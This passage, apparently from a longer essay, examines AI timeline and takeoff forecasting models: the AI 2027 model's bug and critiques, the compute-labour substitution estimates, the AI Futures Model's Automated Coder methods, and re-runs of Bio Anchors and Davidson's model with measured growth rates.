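- **Faster release.** The forecasters argued that companies now release models sooner after finishing them. But if older models waited longer for release, they were finished earlier than the chart shows, and the true trend is slower.
- **Recent data.** METR's doubling time had dropped from seven months to about three and a half. A one-time gain from training AI to work as an agent would look the same.
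- **Easier steps.** For a person, moving from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal saw no measurement behind this, and pointed out that AI has fewer examples of long tasks to learn from.

titotal also thought the model had too many parts for the evidence. By their count it had nine inputs, against eleven data points from METR. The forecasters' preferred version had still more, including a date at which AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The forecasters had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation didn't use it. It used dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgment.

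### What the forecasters changed and what they defended

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published in late 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo traced the impossible multipliers to a bug. The code raised the multiplier from 1.1 to 8.5 in equal proportional steps, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06, at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to use those steps on the multiplier minus 1, which goes from 0.1 to 7.5, so the halfway multiplier should have been √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1, or 1.87. In the intended version, the multiplier can't fall below 1, however far back the calculation runs.

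Fixing this bug alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. The forecasters also corrected problems raised by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few they had found themselves. Together the changes moved the median for the simpler version of the model, with Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

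The corrected multiplier roughly matched six people's estimates of its past values. All six were forecasters on the project or scholars working with it, so the match shows that the code now reflects their beliefs, but it is weaker evidence that those beliefs are right. The superexponential curve also fitted METR's past data better after the fix, while the exponential curve fitted the three earliest models worse. The forecasters called the good fit lucky because they hadn't run this test before publishing.

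They accepted the algebra of the fixed date but rejected the 15-nanosecond test. In their view, the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so someone who lowers the present horizon should lengthen the present doubling time. Under the 10% rule, an AI with a 15-millisecond horizon is about 16 doublings behind one with a 15-minute horizon, and its next doubling would take 24 months. The horizon would then reach infinity in 240 months instead of 45.

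This is a good answer to the test, which changed only one of two linked inputs. But it doesn't address the required horizon. Even with the measured start and doubling time, raising that horizon from ten years to 100 adds only a little over two months.

The forecasters dropped the argument about faster releases and agreed that the recent data were weak evidence. But they now thought superexponential growth was more than 45% likely, even though their next model gave later dates overall. They relied mainly on two arguments, one of which the original write-up had mentioned without endorsing.

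That argument starts from the fact that METR measures horizons by the time humans take to complete tasks. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If building it takes a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Lifland supported this with a thought experiment about human coders sped up 100 times, who could make 100 attempts at a task in the time allowed for one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the coders can recognise a success, they succeed 87% of the time. The argument fails if a horizon measures something like the number of steps in a task, since there would always be tasks with more steps.

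The other argument develops the claim that the steps get easier. Short tasks depend on specialised knowledge, whereas long ones depend more on planning and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another, so an AI that learns them could improve at many long tasks at once.

Both arguments are about long horizons, so they give little reason to think that doublings were already getting 10% easier at 15 minutes. Lifland expects the effect to become substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months, and he judged the formula too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. He kept it because he found no better formula that was equally simple.

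In the new model the median shrinkage is 8%, which moves the limit from 10d to 12.5d. The shrinkage also has a range, so part of the structural choice is now an input. Growth is exponential when the shrinkage is 0% and slower than exponential when it is negative. The range still doesn't cover curves like titotal's, which accelerate without reaching infinity.

The forecasters agreed that the RE-Bench component had little point and removed it. They disagreed that the model was too complicated, because with a simpler one they would have had to adjust for the missing factors by hand. They also disagreed that people should ignore such an uncertain model when making decisions, because the alternative is to rely on intuition alone.

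### Whether scarce computing power limits AI research

The choice of equations can also determine whether a model allows a fast takeoff at all. AI that automates research multiplies the number of researchers, but experiments need chips. If the equations don't let thinking replace experiments, a company with a fixed stock of chips soon gains little from more researchers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far one can replace the other. They write the improvement of algorithms, A, as

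dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

K is the compute available for research and L is cognitive labour, human or AI. The function F combines them into research effort. The exponent φ is below 1 if proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. θ is a constant.

The result then depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, inside F. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ%. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If they are complements, the scarcer input limits the total. The table shows how research effort changes as labour grows and compute stays fixed, when F weights the two inputs equally.

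| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 1,000,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 30 times | about 250,000 times |

Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows along with A. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates without limit when φ + λ is greater than 1. This matches the comparison of m with β in the research-taste equation, with λ in place of m and 1 − φ in place of β. If σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, and the same acceleration requires φ to be above 1. But if φ were above 1, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI help, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

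The estimate of σ is based on how compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to staff. The data consist of 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They include headcounts, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training.

They did this under two specifications. The baseline puts raw research compute into F. The alternative replaces it with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, which is a constant times research compute divided by training compute.

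| What labour combines with | Estimated σ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 |

The estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value an elasticity can take in this model. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. A takeoff driven by software alone is possible under the baseline but practically impossible under the alternative.

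The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if it could replace staff. But the largest models grew so quickly that one near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests that staff couldn't easily replace experiments.

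Both estimates are fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. According to one news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Under this assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the second estimate can reflect only changes in headcount. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

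The baseline has better data, but its σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, though the estimate moved from above 1 to below it. With a standard error of 0.10, the true value could be on either side of 1. The estimate for experiments stayed near or below zero in all their checks.

They also give a reason to doubt the baseline. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change σ, but it changed σ completely. This test is weaker than it looks, because research compute in their data is just training compute divided by three.

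The dispute is over whether small experiments predict what happens in large models. A company that can learn what it needs at a thousandth of the scale can run a thousand times as many experiments. This fixed advantage raises the ceiling once, but AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments to remove the ceiling.

An analyst who varied only the inputs, sampling σ within two standard errors of the baseline estimate, would never see a bottleneck. That range runs from 1.9 to 3.3, and compute and labour are substitutes at every value in it.

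Later models treat the compute bottleneck differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds experimental compute as a separate input, whose scarcity may weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out this bottleneck and studies when AI labour can replace human labour, so its conditions for an explosion don't cover cases where a shortage of compute would prevent one.

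### Comparing models that have different equations

Switching off a component is one way to see what it does. When titotal removed the speed-up from AI research in the preferred version of the AI 2027 model, Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder became four years later. The peak of the distribution did not move, so comparing only the most likely dates would have missed the effect.

Switching off part of a model can also stop it from fitting current data. If AI already contributes to today's progress, removing that contribution without adjusting anything else makes the model too slow from the start. The analyst has to refit the remaining parts to current data before comparing the two versions. The AI Futures Project found a related error in its own model. The code treated today's progress as what humans alone would have produced, which was becoming less true. If the error had stayed,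 the forecasts would have been too early, because the code would have matched today's time-horizon trend to too little growth in effective compute.

Adding a missing component is equally informative. In August 2026 the forecasters made the model account for the training needed before a better algorithm produces a better AI, a delay that no setting of the earlier inputs represented directly. The model's takeoffs became somewhat slower, and very fast ones became less likely.

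Analysts can also run rival models on the same inputs, as Whitfill and Wu did with their two specifications. The models must then forecast the same milestone, and each input must mean the same thing in both. For example, a doubling time of 4.5 months applies to every doubling on an exponential curve but only to the first on a superexponential one.

If several model structures remain plausible, a forecaster can weight them and combine their probabilities. Suppose a takeoff within a year has a 60% chance if compute and labour are substitutes and a 5% chance if they are complements. The combined chance is 32.5% with equal weights and 16% with 80% of the weight on complements. Averaging the estimates of 2.58 and −0.10 instead would be a mistake, because the result, 1.24, implies that compute and labour are substitutes and leaves out the possibility of a bottleneck. The weights are judgments,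 so it helps to publish the separate results beside the combined one.

### Three ways to set the Automated Coder requirement

The August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model combines structures in this way. The model's original version used the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. The AI Futures Project came to see this as a serious weakness, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The new version can estimate the requirement from the time horizon, coding uplift or revenue.

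**Time horizon.** The model extends METR's trend as effective compute grows, until it reaches the horizon that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs.

The model relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, which takes about a year. The forecasters expect growth to slow, so they assume that revenue will grow by a factor of five to seven each year. They then guess what revenue would be when the Automated Coder arrives. The model doesn't separately represent other things that affect revenue, such as profit margins and the share of compute that serves customers.

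The full model already calculates coding uplift by combining human and AI labour on tasks of varying difficulty. It calibrates this calculation using today's uplift, the spread of task difficulties, and the capability at which AI can do all the tasks. The model infers that capability from the current doubling time of (uplift − 1), which the forecaster supplies. The share of tasks automated follows an S-shaped curve whose ceiling is above 100%. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, humans would always be better at some important coding, so this choice of equation helps guarantee that an Automated Coder eventually arrives.

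The simpler three-number uplift model, with Kokotajlo's medians of 2 now, 5 months per doubling and 20 required, gives a wait of 21 months from August 2026. Changing the growth rule while keeping his three numbers and the present speed of progress gives these dates:

| Growth rule | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| Each doubling of uplift minus 1 takes 10% less time than the last | 18 | February 2028 |
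| Uplift itself grows exponentially | 33 | May 2029 |

The 10% rule shortens this wait by only about 15%, whereas it halved the wait in the time-horizon model. The wait here spans just over four doublings, compared with 16 in that model, so the shrinkage compounds over fewer doublings. This supports the forecasters' claim that the dispute over superexponential growth matters much less for uplift.

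The choice of what to extrapolate matters more. If uplift itself grew exponentially, it would have been 1 in October 2025 and 0.5 in December 2024. An uplift of 0.5 would mean that AI tools halved programmers' speed, which is implausible because programmers could have stopped using them. Extrapolating uplift minus 1 instead fixes this, as it did for the progress multiplier in the AI 2027 code, which had the same problem.

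The forecasters gave uplift the most weight, partly because they think its value at the Automated Coder milestone is the easiest of the three to specify. Its current value is harder to measure than a time horizon, so using uplift reduces uncertainty about the end point but increases uncertainty about the starting point.

### How independent the three methods are

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date "independently". He said he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head. But Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift inputs.

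Even without looking at the results, a person who guesses every input can let the same view of AI progress influence all of them. Someone who expects the Automated Coder in 2028 may find a required uplift of 20 reasonable, along with a required revenue that implies 2028. The evidence for the methods also overlaps, since a more capable model from Anthropic can raise both the company's revenue and its staff's estimates of uplift.

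The methods also use the same projection of effective compute to determine when AI meets each requirement. If the projected growth were a third too high throughout, all three waits would become about a third longer, and their dates would still agree.

How much the agreement is worth depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Suppose each method has a typical error s, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The typical error of their average is then

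s × √((1 + 2ρ) / 3)

With independent errors, this is 0.58s, so using three methods cuts the error by 42%. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.93s, a 7% cut. Nobody has measured the correlation for these methods, but it is probably high because they share equations and one person guessed the inputs. Kokotajlo made his forecast only slightly more confident because of the agreement, which seems about right. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set the inputs for each method without seeing one another's answers, although the methods would still all depend on the same projection of effective compute.

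## Publishing a model so that others can check it

Outsiders can try their own inputs in a forecasting model, or find faults its developers missed, only if they have access to it. For example, titotal used public code to work out the fixed date in the AI 2027 model.

Economists learned this from a well-known mistake, described in Saltelli and Funtowicz's 2014 essay *When All Models Are Wrong* (*Issues in Science and Technology*). Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff had concluded that public debt above 90% of a country's GDP was unsafe. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts later traced the finding to a coding error, but by then it had contributed to months of debate over austerity, which continued after the error was found.

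### What an outsider needs

An outsider needs the equations to judge whether a model makes sense, and the code to check whether it implements them correctly. In the AI 2027 timelines model, the code used a different formula for the progress multiplier from the one Lifland intended, which made the median date nine months too early.

Written descriptions can go wrong too. The GATE documentation from Epoch AI has an equation for the waste that occurs when an economy builds up ordinary capital quickly:

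total investment = I + a × I² / (2K)

K is the existing capital, I is the part of the investment that becomes new capital, and a is a delay in years. In the example beside the equation, a year's investment equals the whole existing stock, a is one year, and the stated loss is around 70%. But solving the equation gives I = 0.73K, so 73% of the investment survives and 27% is lost. The text probably swaps the two shares. Someone who read only the text would think fast growth is much harder in GATE than it is under the equation. The code would show which version the simulations use.

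An outsider checking the model needs to know each input's distribution, its source and any correlation with other inputs. If they know the source, they can replace an old measurement with a newer one. Forecasters should also mark every value that is a guess, because a guess and a measurement look the same on a slider. The AI Futures Project warns that only some of its inputs are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Readers can't tell from this general warning whether the inputs that move the forecast most are among the guesses. At least one of those inputs is a guess, since nobody has measured the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs.

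Finally, old versions have to stay available, with dates and a record of what changed. The AGI dates quoted for the Full Takeoff Model come from different settings, so anyone testing the 2023 forecast has to know which settings produced it. The AI Futures Project adds dated notes when it corrects a post. In one from January 2026, it explains that a corrected chart moved the superhuman coder's date slightly later, but it doesn't give the size of the change. Kwa's post for METR gives his model's median as late 2032 in the introduction and mid-2032 further down. The difference is small, but a reader has to rerun Kwa's notebook to find out which is current.

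### What each model lets a reader change

All three of the larger models have interactive websites, but they leave different things fixed.

| Model | A reader can change | Fixed or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Inputs, their ranges and their correlations | Quality and supply of training data |
| GATE | Inputs, and three optional add-ons | Productivity growth unrelated to AI |
| AI Futures Model | Inputs, the growth rule for the time horizon, and whether some components are on | Automation of chip research and chip production |

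The Full Takeoff Model gives outsiders the most control over the Monte Carlo simulation. According to the instructions in Epoch AI's code repository, *Full Takeoff Model*, a user copies a spreadsheet and enters an aggressive, a best-guess and a conservative value for each input, which the code treats as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The user sets the correlations in another tab. The repository is less helpful to someone who wants to read the code, since Epoch AI recommends on the front page not looking at it until somebody has cleaned it up. The history of 692 changes preserves the older code, but there are no published releases to identify the version behind Davidson's report.

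Trent Kannegieter used the model's website to test one of his five objections to Davidson's dates. He thought that adding researchers speeds up progress less than Davidson assumed, because they get in one another's way. When he raised the model's penalty for this, the predicted date of full automation moved from 2040 to 2045. He also worried about worsening training data and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but neither is an input to the model, so he could only estimate those delays separately. He put the delay from an invasion at 20 months.

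An AI can often make up for less training by using more compute when it runs, for instance by making many attempts at a problem. Davidson's model could represent this trade-off, but he had turned it off by default. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unnamed reviewer argued that it should be on, because the results were very sensitive to it and developers would certainly use it. The reviewer's own analysis allowed at most about three orders of magnitude of substitution. At that limit, an AI trained with 10³³ FLOP could do work for which Davidson's best guess is 10³⁶, though it would need far more compute to run. Effective compute would take about six years to grow that much at the threefold yearly rate in Davidson's first rough calculation, and a little under three years at the rate Kwa assumes for early 2026, about 13-fold a year.

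The objection has held up. GATE, published two years later, includes the trade-off as a standard part of the model. One of GATE's reviewers asked whether including it changed the results. A published sensitivity analysis could have answered that question.

That reviewer was Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who spent about three hours on the paper and skimmed some of it. His main objection, in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, was that GATE's assumptions effectively leave out superhuman performance, in either speed or quality. He suspected that changing the inputs couldn't make up for this, but he wasn't sure, partly because he had trouble with the website and one of his simulations never finished.

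GATE's equations suggest he was largely right. The rate of software progress depends on research spending and on how advanced the software already is. An AI that does research better than any human therefore speeds up research only indirectly, by enlarging the economy that pays for it. A reader could raise the returns to research spending, but this would also make today's human research more productive, so it wouldn't isolate the effect of better AI researchers.

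Users can also choose inputs that the GATE software handles badly. The program searches step by step for the best path of investment, and this search fails for some inputs. Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the inputs slightly and run the model again. If the result changes sharply, the search probably failed.

The AI Futures Model lets readers choose whether the time horizon grows exponentially, faster than that (superexponentially) or slower. When Kokotajlo switched his own forecast from superexponential to exponential growth, the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. Exponential growth with the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030. He doubted that he should have kept his other inputs fixed, because changing the growth rule also changed what he meant by a horizon of a given length, and therefore the horizon an Automated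 Coder would need. Readers who change the same setting won't learn of this problem unless they read his explanation.

Published reviews can point out problems in a model, but they may not be a fair sample of what reviewers thought, because reviewers can refuse publication. Open Philanthropy asked Davidson's reviewer for permission to publish the review. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* records that an academic economist who reviewed that earlier report refused permission.

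### Keeping the model's output apart from the forecaster's judgment

In December 2025 Lifland published his model's output and his own adjusted forecast side by side:

| Forecast | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of the Automated Coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Chance that takeoff lasts less than one year | 26% | 30% |
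| Chance that takeoff lasts less than three years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland moved his date later mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had made the same kind of adjustment to the AI 2027 model's date for the superhuman coder, moving it from December 2028 to 2030, and was later glad he had. This time he adjusted less for mistakes because he considered the new model better tested. He also adjusted his forecast towards a faster takeoff because AI might also automate chip research, chip production and the wider economy, and because researchers might turn to work that needs less compute. A supplement lists the other adjustments he considered.

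If Lifland had published only his adjusted date of mid-2032 and the Automated Coder then arrived in late 2030, readers would conclude that the model had been a year and a half too slow, when its median had been right and his adjustment wrong. Publishing both dates also lets readers check, over several forecasts, whether adjusting by hand helps. Lifland reports success with his earlier adjustment, but this is weak evidence so far because he judged it by his newer views, before any superhuman coder had arrived.

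Publishing an adjustment separately also lets readers undo it if they disagree with it. Someone who expects synthetic data to prevent a data shortage can subtract the delay attributed to that shortage, if Lifland has given its size. If the forecasters later add data shortages to the model itself, they need to remove the old adjustment for them, or they will count the same delay twice.

Some judgments can't be checked even when the forecaster discloses them. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but gave more probability to both very early and very late dates. He considered, among other things, private information that pointed towards somewhat earlier dates. Readers learn only the direction of its effect, but he published the model's output separately, so the private information doesn't affect that output. By September 2026 the home page of the AI Futures Project showed the team members' own probability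 distributions and linked separately to the interactive model.

### Sensitivity auditing

Once a model is published in full, critics can check it with sensitivity auditing, a checklist of seven rules that Saltelli and Funtowicz propose for models used to make policy. The checklist includes the numerical tests of ordinary sensitivity analysis, but critics also examine who built the model and why, whether it answers the right question, what it assumes, and whether its figures are more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) turns the rules into questions, several of which apply to the AI Futures Model.

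Publishing a model lets others check whether a simpler one would do. Lo Piano and colleagues note that a straight line based only on irrigated area can closely reproduce the water-use estimates of global irrigation models with dozens of inputs. Kwa's eight-input model is a similar test of the AI Futures Model, which has 33 inputs. Kwa concluded that the larger model's results survive simplification fairly well, but he built his model from the larger one, so the two could share errors. He also says that his model can't forecast takeoff, because it doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill. Eight inputs may be enough for a rough date, but forecasting the length of the takeoff requires some of the other 25, which include the hardest to estimate.

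A model can also rest on assumptions that the modelers never stated. The AI 2027 timelines model treated further gains in software efficiency as no harder to find than earlier ones. In the model, if AI doubled the speed of software research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. The forecasters admit that they hadn't noticed this assumption. The newer model's date is five years later, and about two of those years come from correcting the assumption and lowering the estimates of how much early AI speeds up research. Lifland names an assumption of the same kind in the newer model, that improvements in data keep pace with improvements in algorithms.

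The checklist also looks for spurious precision. Saltelli and Funtowicz illustrate it with a museum guard who says that a fossil is 60 million and 9 years old, because it was 60 million years old when he started work nine years ago. In the AI Futures Model, the multiple that determines whether better research taste alone makes progress accelerate comes from two inputs:

2^(0.315 / 0.248 − 1) = 1.21

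Nobody knows either input to three digits, but it is better to keep those digits in the calculation, round the result, and publish the spread next to it. Rounding the inputs to 0.3 and 0.2 first gives 1.41, which adds another error. The AI Futures Project, for example, rounds the multiple to 1.2 and also reports the share of simulations in which progress accelerates.

### Whether sliders make guesses look like knowledge

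A website with sliders and dated milestones can make a forecast look better founded than it is. Each slider starts at somebody's guess, and a visitor who moves two of them and sees the date shift by a year may conclude the date is known to within a year. Complexity makes this worse. Saltelli and Funtowicz mention a safety model for nuclear waste with 286 interacting parts, which even experts can't follow. They recommend simple models for policy, so that people affected by a decision can see how the assumptions lead to the result.

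The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters rely on guesses whether or not they build a model, and that a model makes the guesses visible, so readers who disagree can change them. This has worked to some extent. Critics found faults in the AI 2027 model, and the forecasters' corrections moved its median by more than two years. Nobody could have found such faults in a date that came from intuition. But these critics read the code. Sliders alone would not have exposed the faults, because they change the model's values but not its equations.

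The model also influences the forecasters themselves. Kokotajlo's intuition was that the Automated Coder was less than five years away. The model gave later dates, and he mostly went with them, although he said he didn't trust the model very much. This was reasonable if he can guess the inputs better than the date itself. That is plausible for the growth of compute, which has a long record, but doubtful for the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs.

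## Re-running older models with measured inputs

A forecast can miss because its inputs were wrong, because its equations were wrong, or both. A few years later, an analyst can often tell these apart by keeping the old equations and replacing the predicted inputs with measured ones. Let P be the original prediction, P′ the prediction after the replacement, and O what actually happened. The total error then splits into two parts:

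O − P = (P′ − P) + (O − P′)

The inputs caused the first part. The second part comes from the equations, or from inputs that nobody has measured.

Climate scientists have done something similar. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature, the earliest from 1970. Each depended on the model's physics and on its forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other factors. Forcing depends on future emissions, which climate scientists can't be expected to predict. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the temperatures that followed, and 14 were consistent with observations when the comparison was of warming per unit of forcing. This second comparison didn't require re-running the old models, because warming is roughly proportional to forcing.

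The middle scenario of a 1988 climate model overestimated later warming by about 54%, but its forcing also rose 27% faster than the real forcing did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model projected about 21% too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements. Adjusting for forcing can also make a model look worse. One projection from 1970 matched the observed temperatures but had too much warming per unit of forcing. Like several others of its time, it ignored the heat that oceans absorb and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two errors cancelled.

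### Bio Anchors with measured growth

In February 2026 Scott Alexander compared the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson had predicted with Epoch AI's later measurements. The table is based on his account in Astral Codex Ten.

| Yearly growth | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips and data centres | close to the measured rate | part of physical compute |
| Compute per dollar | close to the measured rate | part of physical compute |
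| Length of training runs | left out | part of physical compute |
| Physical compute (the three combined) | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Total effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 is the predicted growth of effective compute, 3.6, divided by the predicted algorithmic progress. The measured growth of physical compute alone is also 3.6.

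A rough re-run shows how much each error matters. Alexander puts the compute used to train GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, at about 10²³ FLOP, and the distance from there to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude. Dividing that distance by each growth rate gives these dates:

| Growth rates used | Yearly growth | Arrival of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| All predicted | 3.6 times | 2042 |
| Measured physical compute only | 4.7 times | 2038 |
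| Measured algorithmic progress only | 8.3 times | 2033 |
| All measured | 10.7 times | 2032 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone accounts for nine of the ten years, which supports Alexander's view that this input caused most of the error. The starting date of 2042 is earlier than the Bio Anchors median of about 2050 because Cotra expected spending growth to slow, whereas this calculation keeps every rate constant.

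### One study of image classifiers

Cotra took her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They took six leading image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it performed as well as AlexNet had in 2012, and recorded how much compute this took. The 2019 classifier needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew 1.7 times a year.

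Cotra knew of only one other systematic study, Grace's from 2013, which covered six areas of computing and suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months. Cotra didn't examine it closely because most of it was about tasks other than machine learning.

She then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, with a halving time of about two and a half years, or 1.3 times a year. She gave two reasons:

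- Researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, but nobody can test improvements on a transformative AI that doesn't exist yet.
- Such an AI might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control.

She warned that there was a lot of room for judgment here and that some readers would adjust in the other direction.

Without her adjustment, the rough calculation gives 2038 instead of 2042. With the measured rate of 3.0, it gives 2033. So the adjustment accounts for a little under four years of the error, and the study itself accounts for about five.

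The study gave a low figure because matching AlexNet is an easy task by later standards. Alexander notes that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models. At a performance level that a modern model reaches with only 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations tested together gave about an 8-fold gain over an older type of network. The gain was much larger at the scale of 2023, and 72% of it (measured in logarithms) came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

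The Bio Anchors equations multiply compute by an efficiency factor that is the same at every scale. But if some algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs, part of the measured 3.0 depends on how fast compute has grown. Algorithmic progress would then slow whenever compute growth slowed, and a re-run that treats the two as separate inputs would not capture this.

### Two changes to the Full Takeoff Model

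John Crox, who posts on LessWrong as johncrox, re-ran the Full Takeoff Model in early 2025. He changed its growth rates and its training requirement, and recorded when the model predicted full automation of the economy:

| Change | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth of effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox attributed about half of the total shift to faster growth. That is right if growth changes first, because it then accounts for about five of the roughly eleven years. If the requirement changes first, that change accounts for eight years and faster growth for only about three.

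Alexander says that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model gives a date of 2030. But the new growth rates alone give late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from the lower requirement, which nobody has measured.

**The growth rates.** Crox compared Epoch AI's figures with the original settings on the model's website.

| Yearly growth | Original settings | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
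| Spending on training | 1.9 times | 2.5 times |
| Compute per dollar | very slow | 1.35 to 1.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | about 1.25 times | 3 times |
| Effective compute | 2.5 times | 12 times |

Alexander's totals were 3.6 predicted and 10.7 measured. The measured totals differ because Crox used four- to fivefold annual growth in physical compute, while Alexander used 3.6-fold. Both used 3 for algorithmic progress. The predicted totals differ because the 2.5 figure is based on the website's settings, while Alexander gives one figure for Cotra and Davidson together.

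The choice affects how much of the error is attributed to each input. In Alexander's comparison, algorithmic progress was off by a factor of 2.3 and physical compute by only 1.3. On the website, algorithmic progress was off by a factor of 2.4 and physical compute by about 2, so the two errors were similar in size.

Crox also had to decide how to enter the measured rate of algorithmic progress, because the website has no setting for it. The website calculates the rate from the growth of research inputs (researchers and compute) and the returns to research. Crox left the returns at 1.25, meaning that each doubling of inputs gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency. He then set inputs to grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, which makes efficiency grow by a factor of about 3 (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

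Crox could have produced the same 3 by leaving input growth unchanged and raising the returns to more than 6. Both settings fit the measured growth rate, but they would produce very different takeoffs. With returns that high, AI that doubled research effort would raise efficiency more than 60-fold. He had good reason to keep the returns at 1.25, since Epoch AI had separately estimated returns in that range.

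Crox lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He judged that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, and used 2.5%. He estimated that those systems had about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. In Davidson's model, going from 1% automation to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, and Crox calculated that a system at 2.5% needs another 5.3.

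Crox had some evidence for the 2.5%. On the RE-Bench research tasks, the best systems scored about as well as human experts when both had about four hours. But a test score doesn't convert directly into a share of research tasks, and Crox admitted that the share was hard to ground in data.

The date is not very sensitive to this guess. With Davidson's spacing of tasks, a share of 1% implies a requirement of about 10³³ FLOP and a share of 10% implies about 3 × 10³¹. At twelvefold growth a year, that difference moves the date by less than a year and a half. The six orders of magnitude affect the date more. Crox tried values from 4.5 to 8, which are more than three years apart at the same growth rate, and these values are also judgments.

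Crox's headline date for full automation, about 2030, is the mean of three scenarios: aggressive (2026), central (2027 or 2028) and conservative (2035). He calculated these dates in spreadsheets instead of the model, and the spreadsheets left out most of the model's feedback between AI, investment and research. In the central and conservative scenarios, he also assumed that growth would slow, because training at the current pace would cost each company hundreds of billions of dollars after 2030. So the 2030 date doesn't come from the older model's equations, and it depends on new forecasts as well as measurements. Any re-run of a forecast whose period hasn't ended also needs new forecasts, because measured inputs stop at the present.

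### Why readers had no warning

Bio Anchors gave a probability of less than 10% to AGI by the date that Alexander takes as the current median. One reason is that Cotra gave some inputs only a single value, so the distribution of dates couldn't reflect uncertainty about them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that two of these inputs, algorithmic efficiency and the falling price of compute, should have had ranges, and concluded that the model was overconfident. He also correctly expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data.

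The blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed that the model's complexity hid how much it depended on one or two inputs. He thought the most important was Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of compute, and mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly.

Ranges would have helped, but probably not enough. Cotra had seen halving times from 13 to 36 months. In the rough calculation, these give dates from 2037 to 2042, so even the earliest is later than 2033, the date the measured rate gives.

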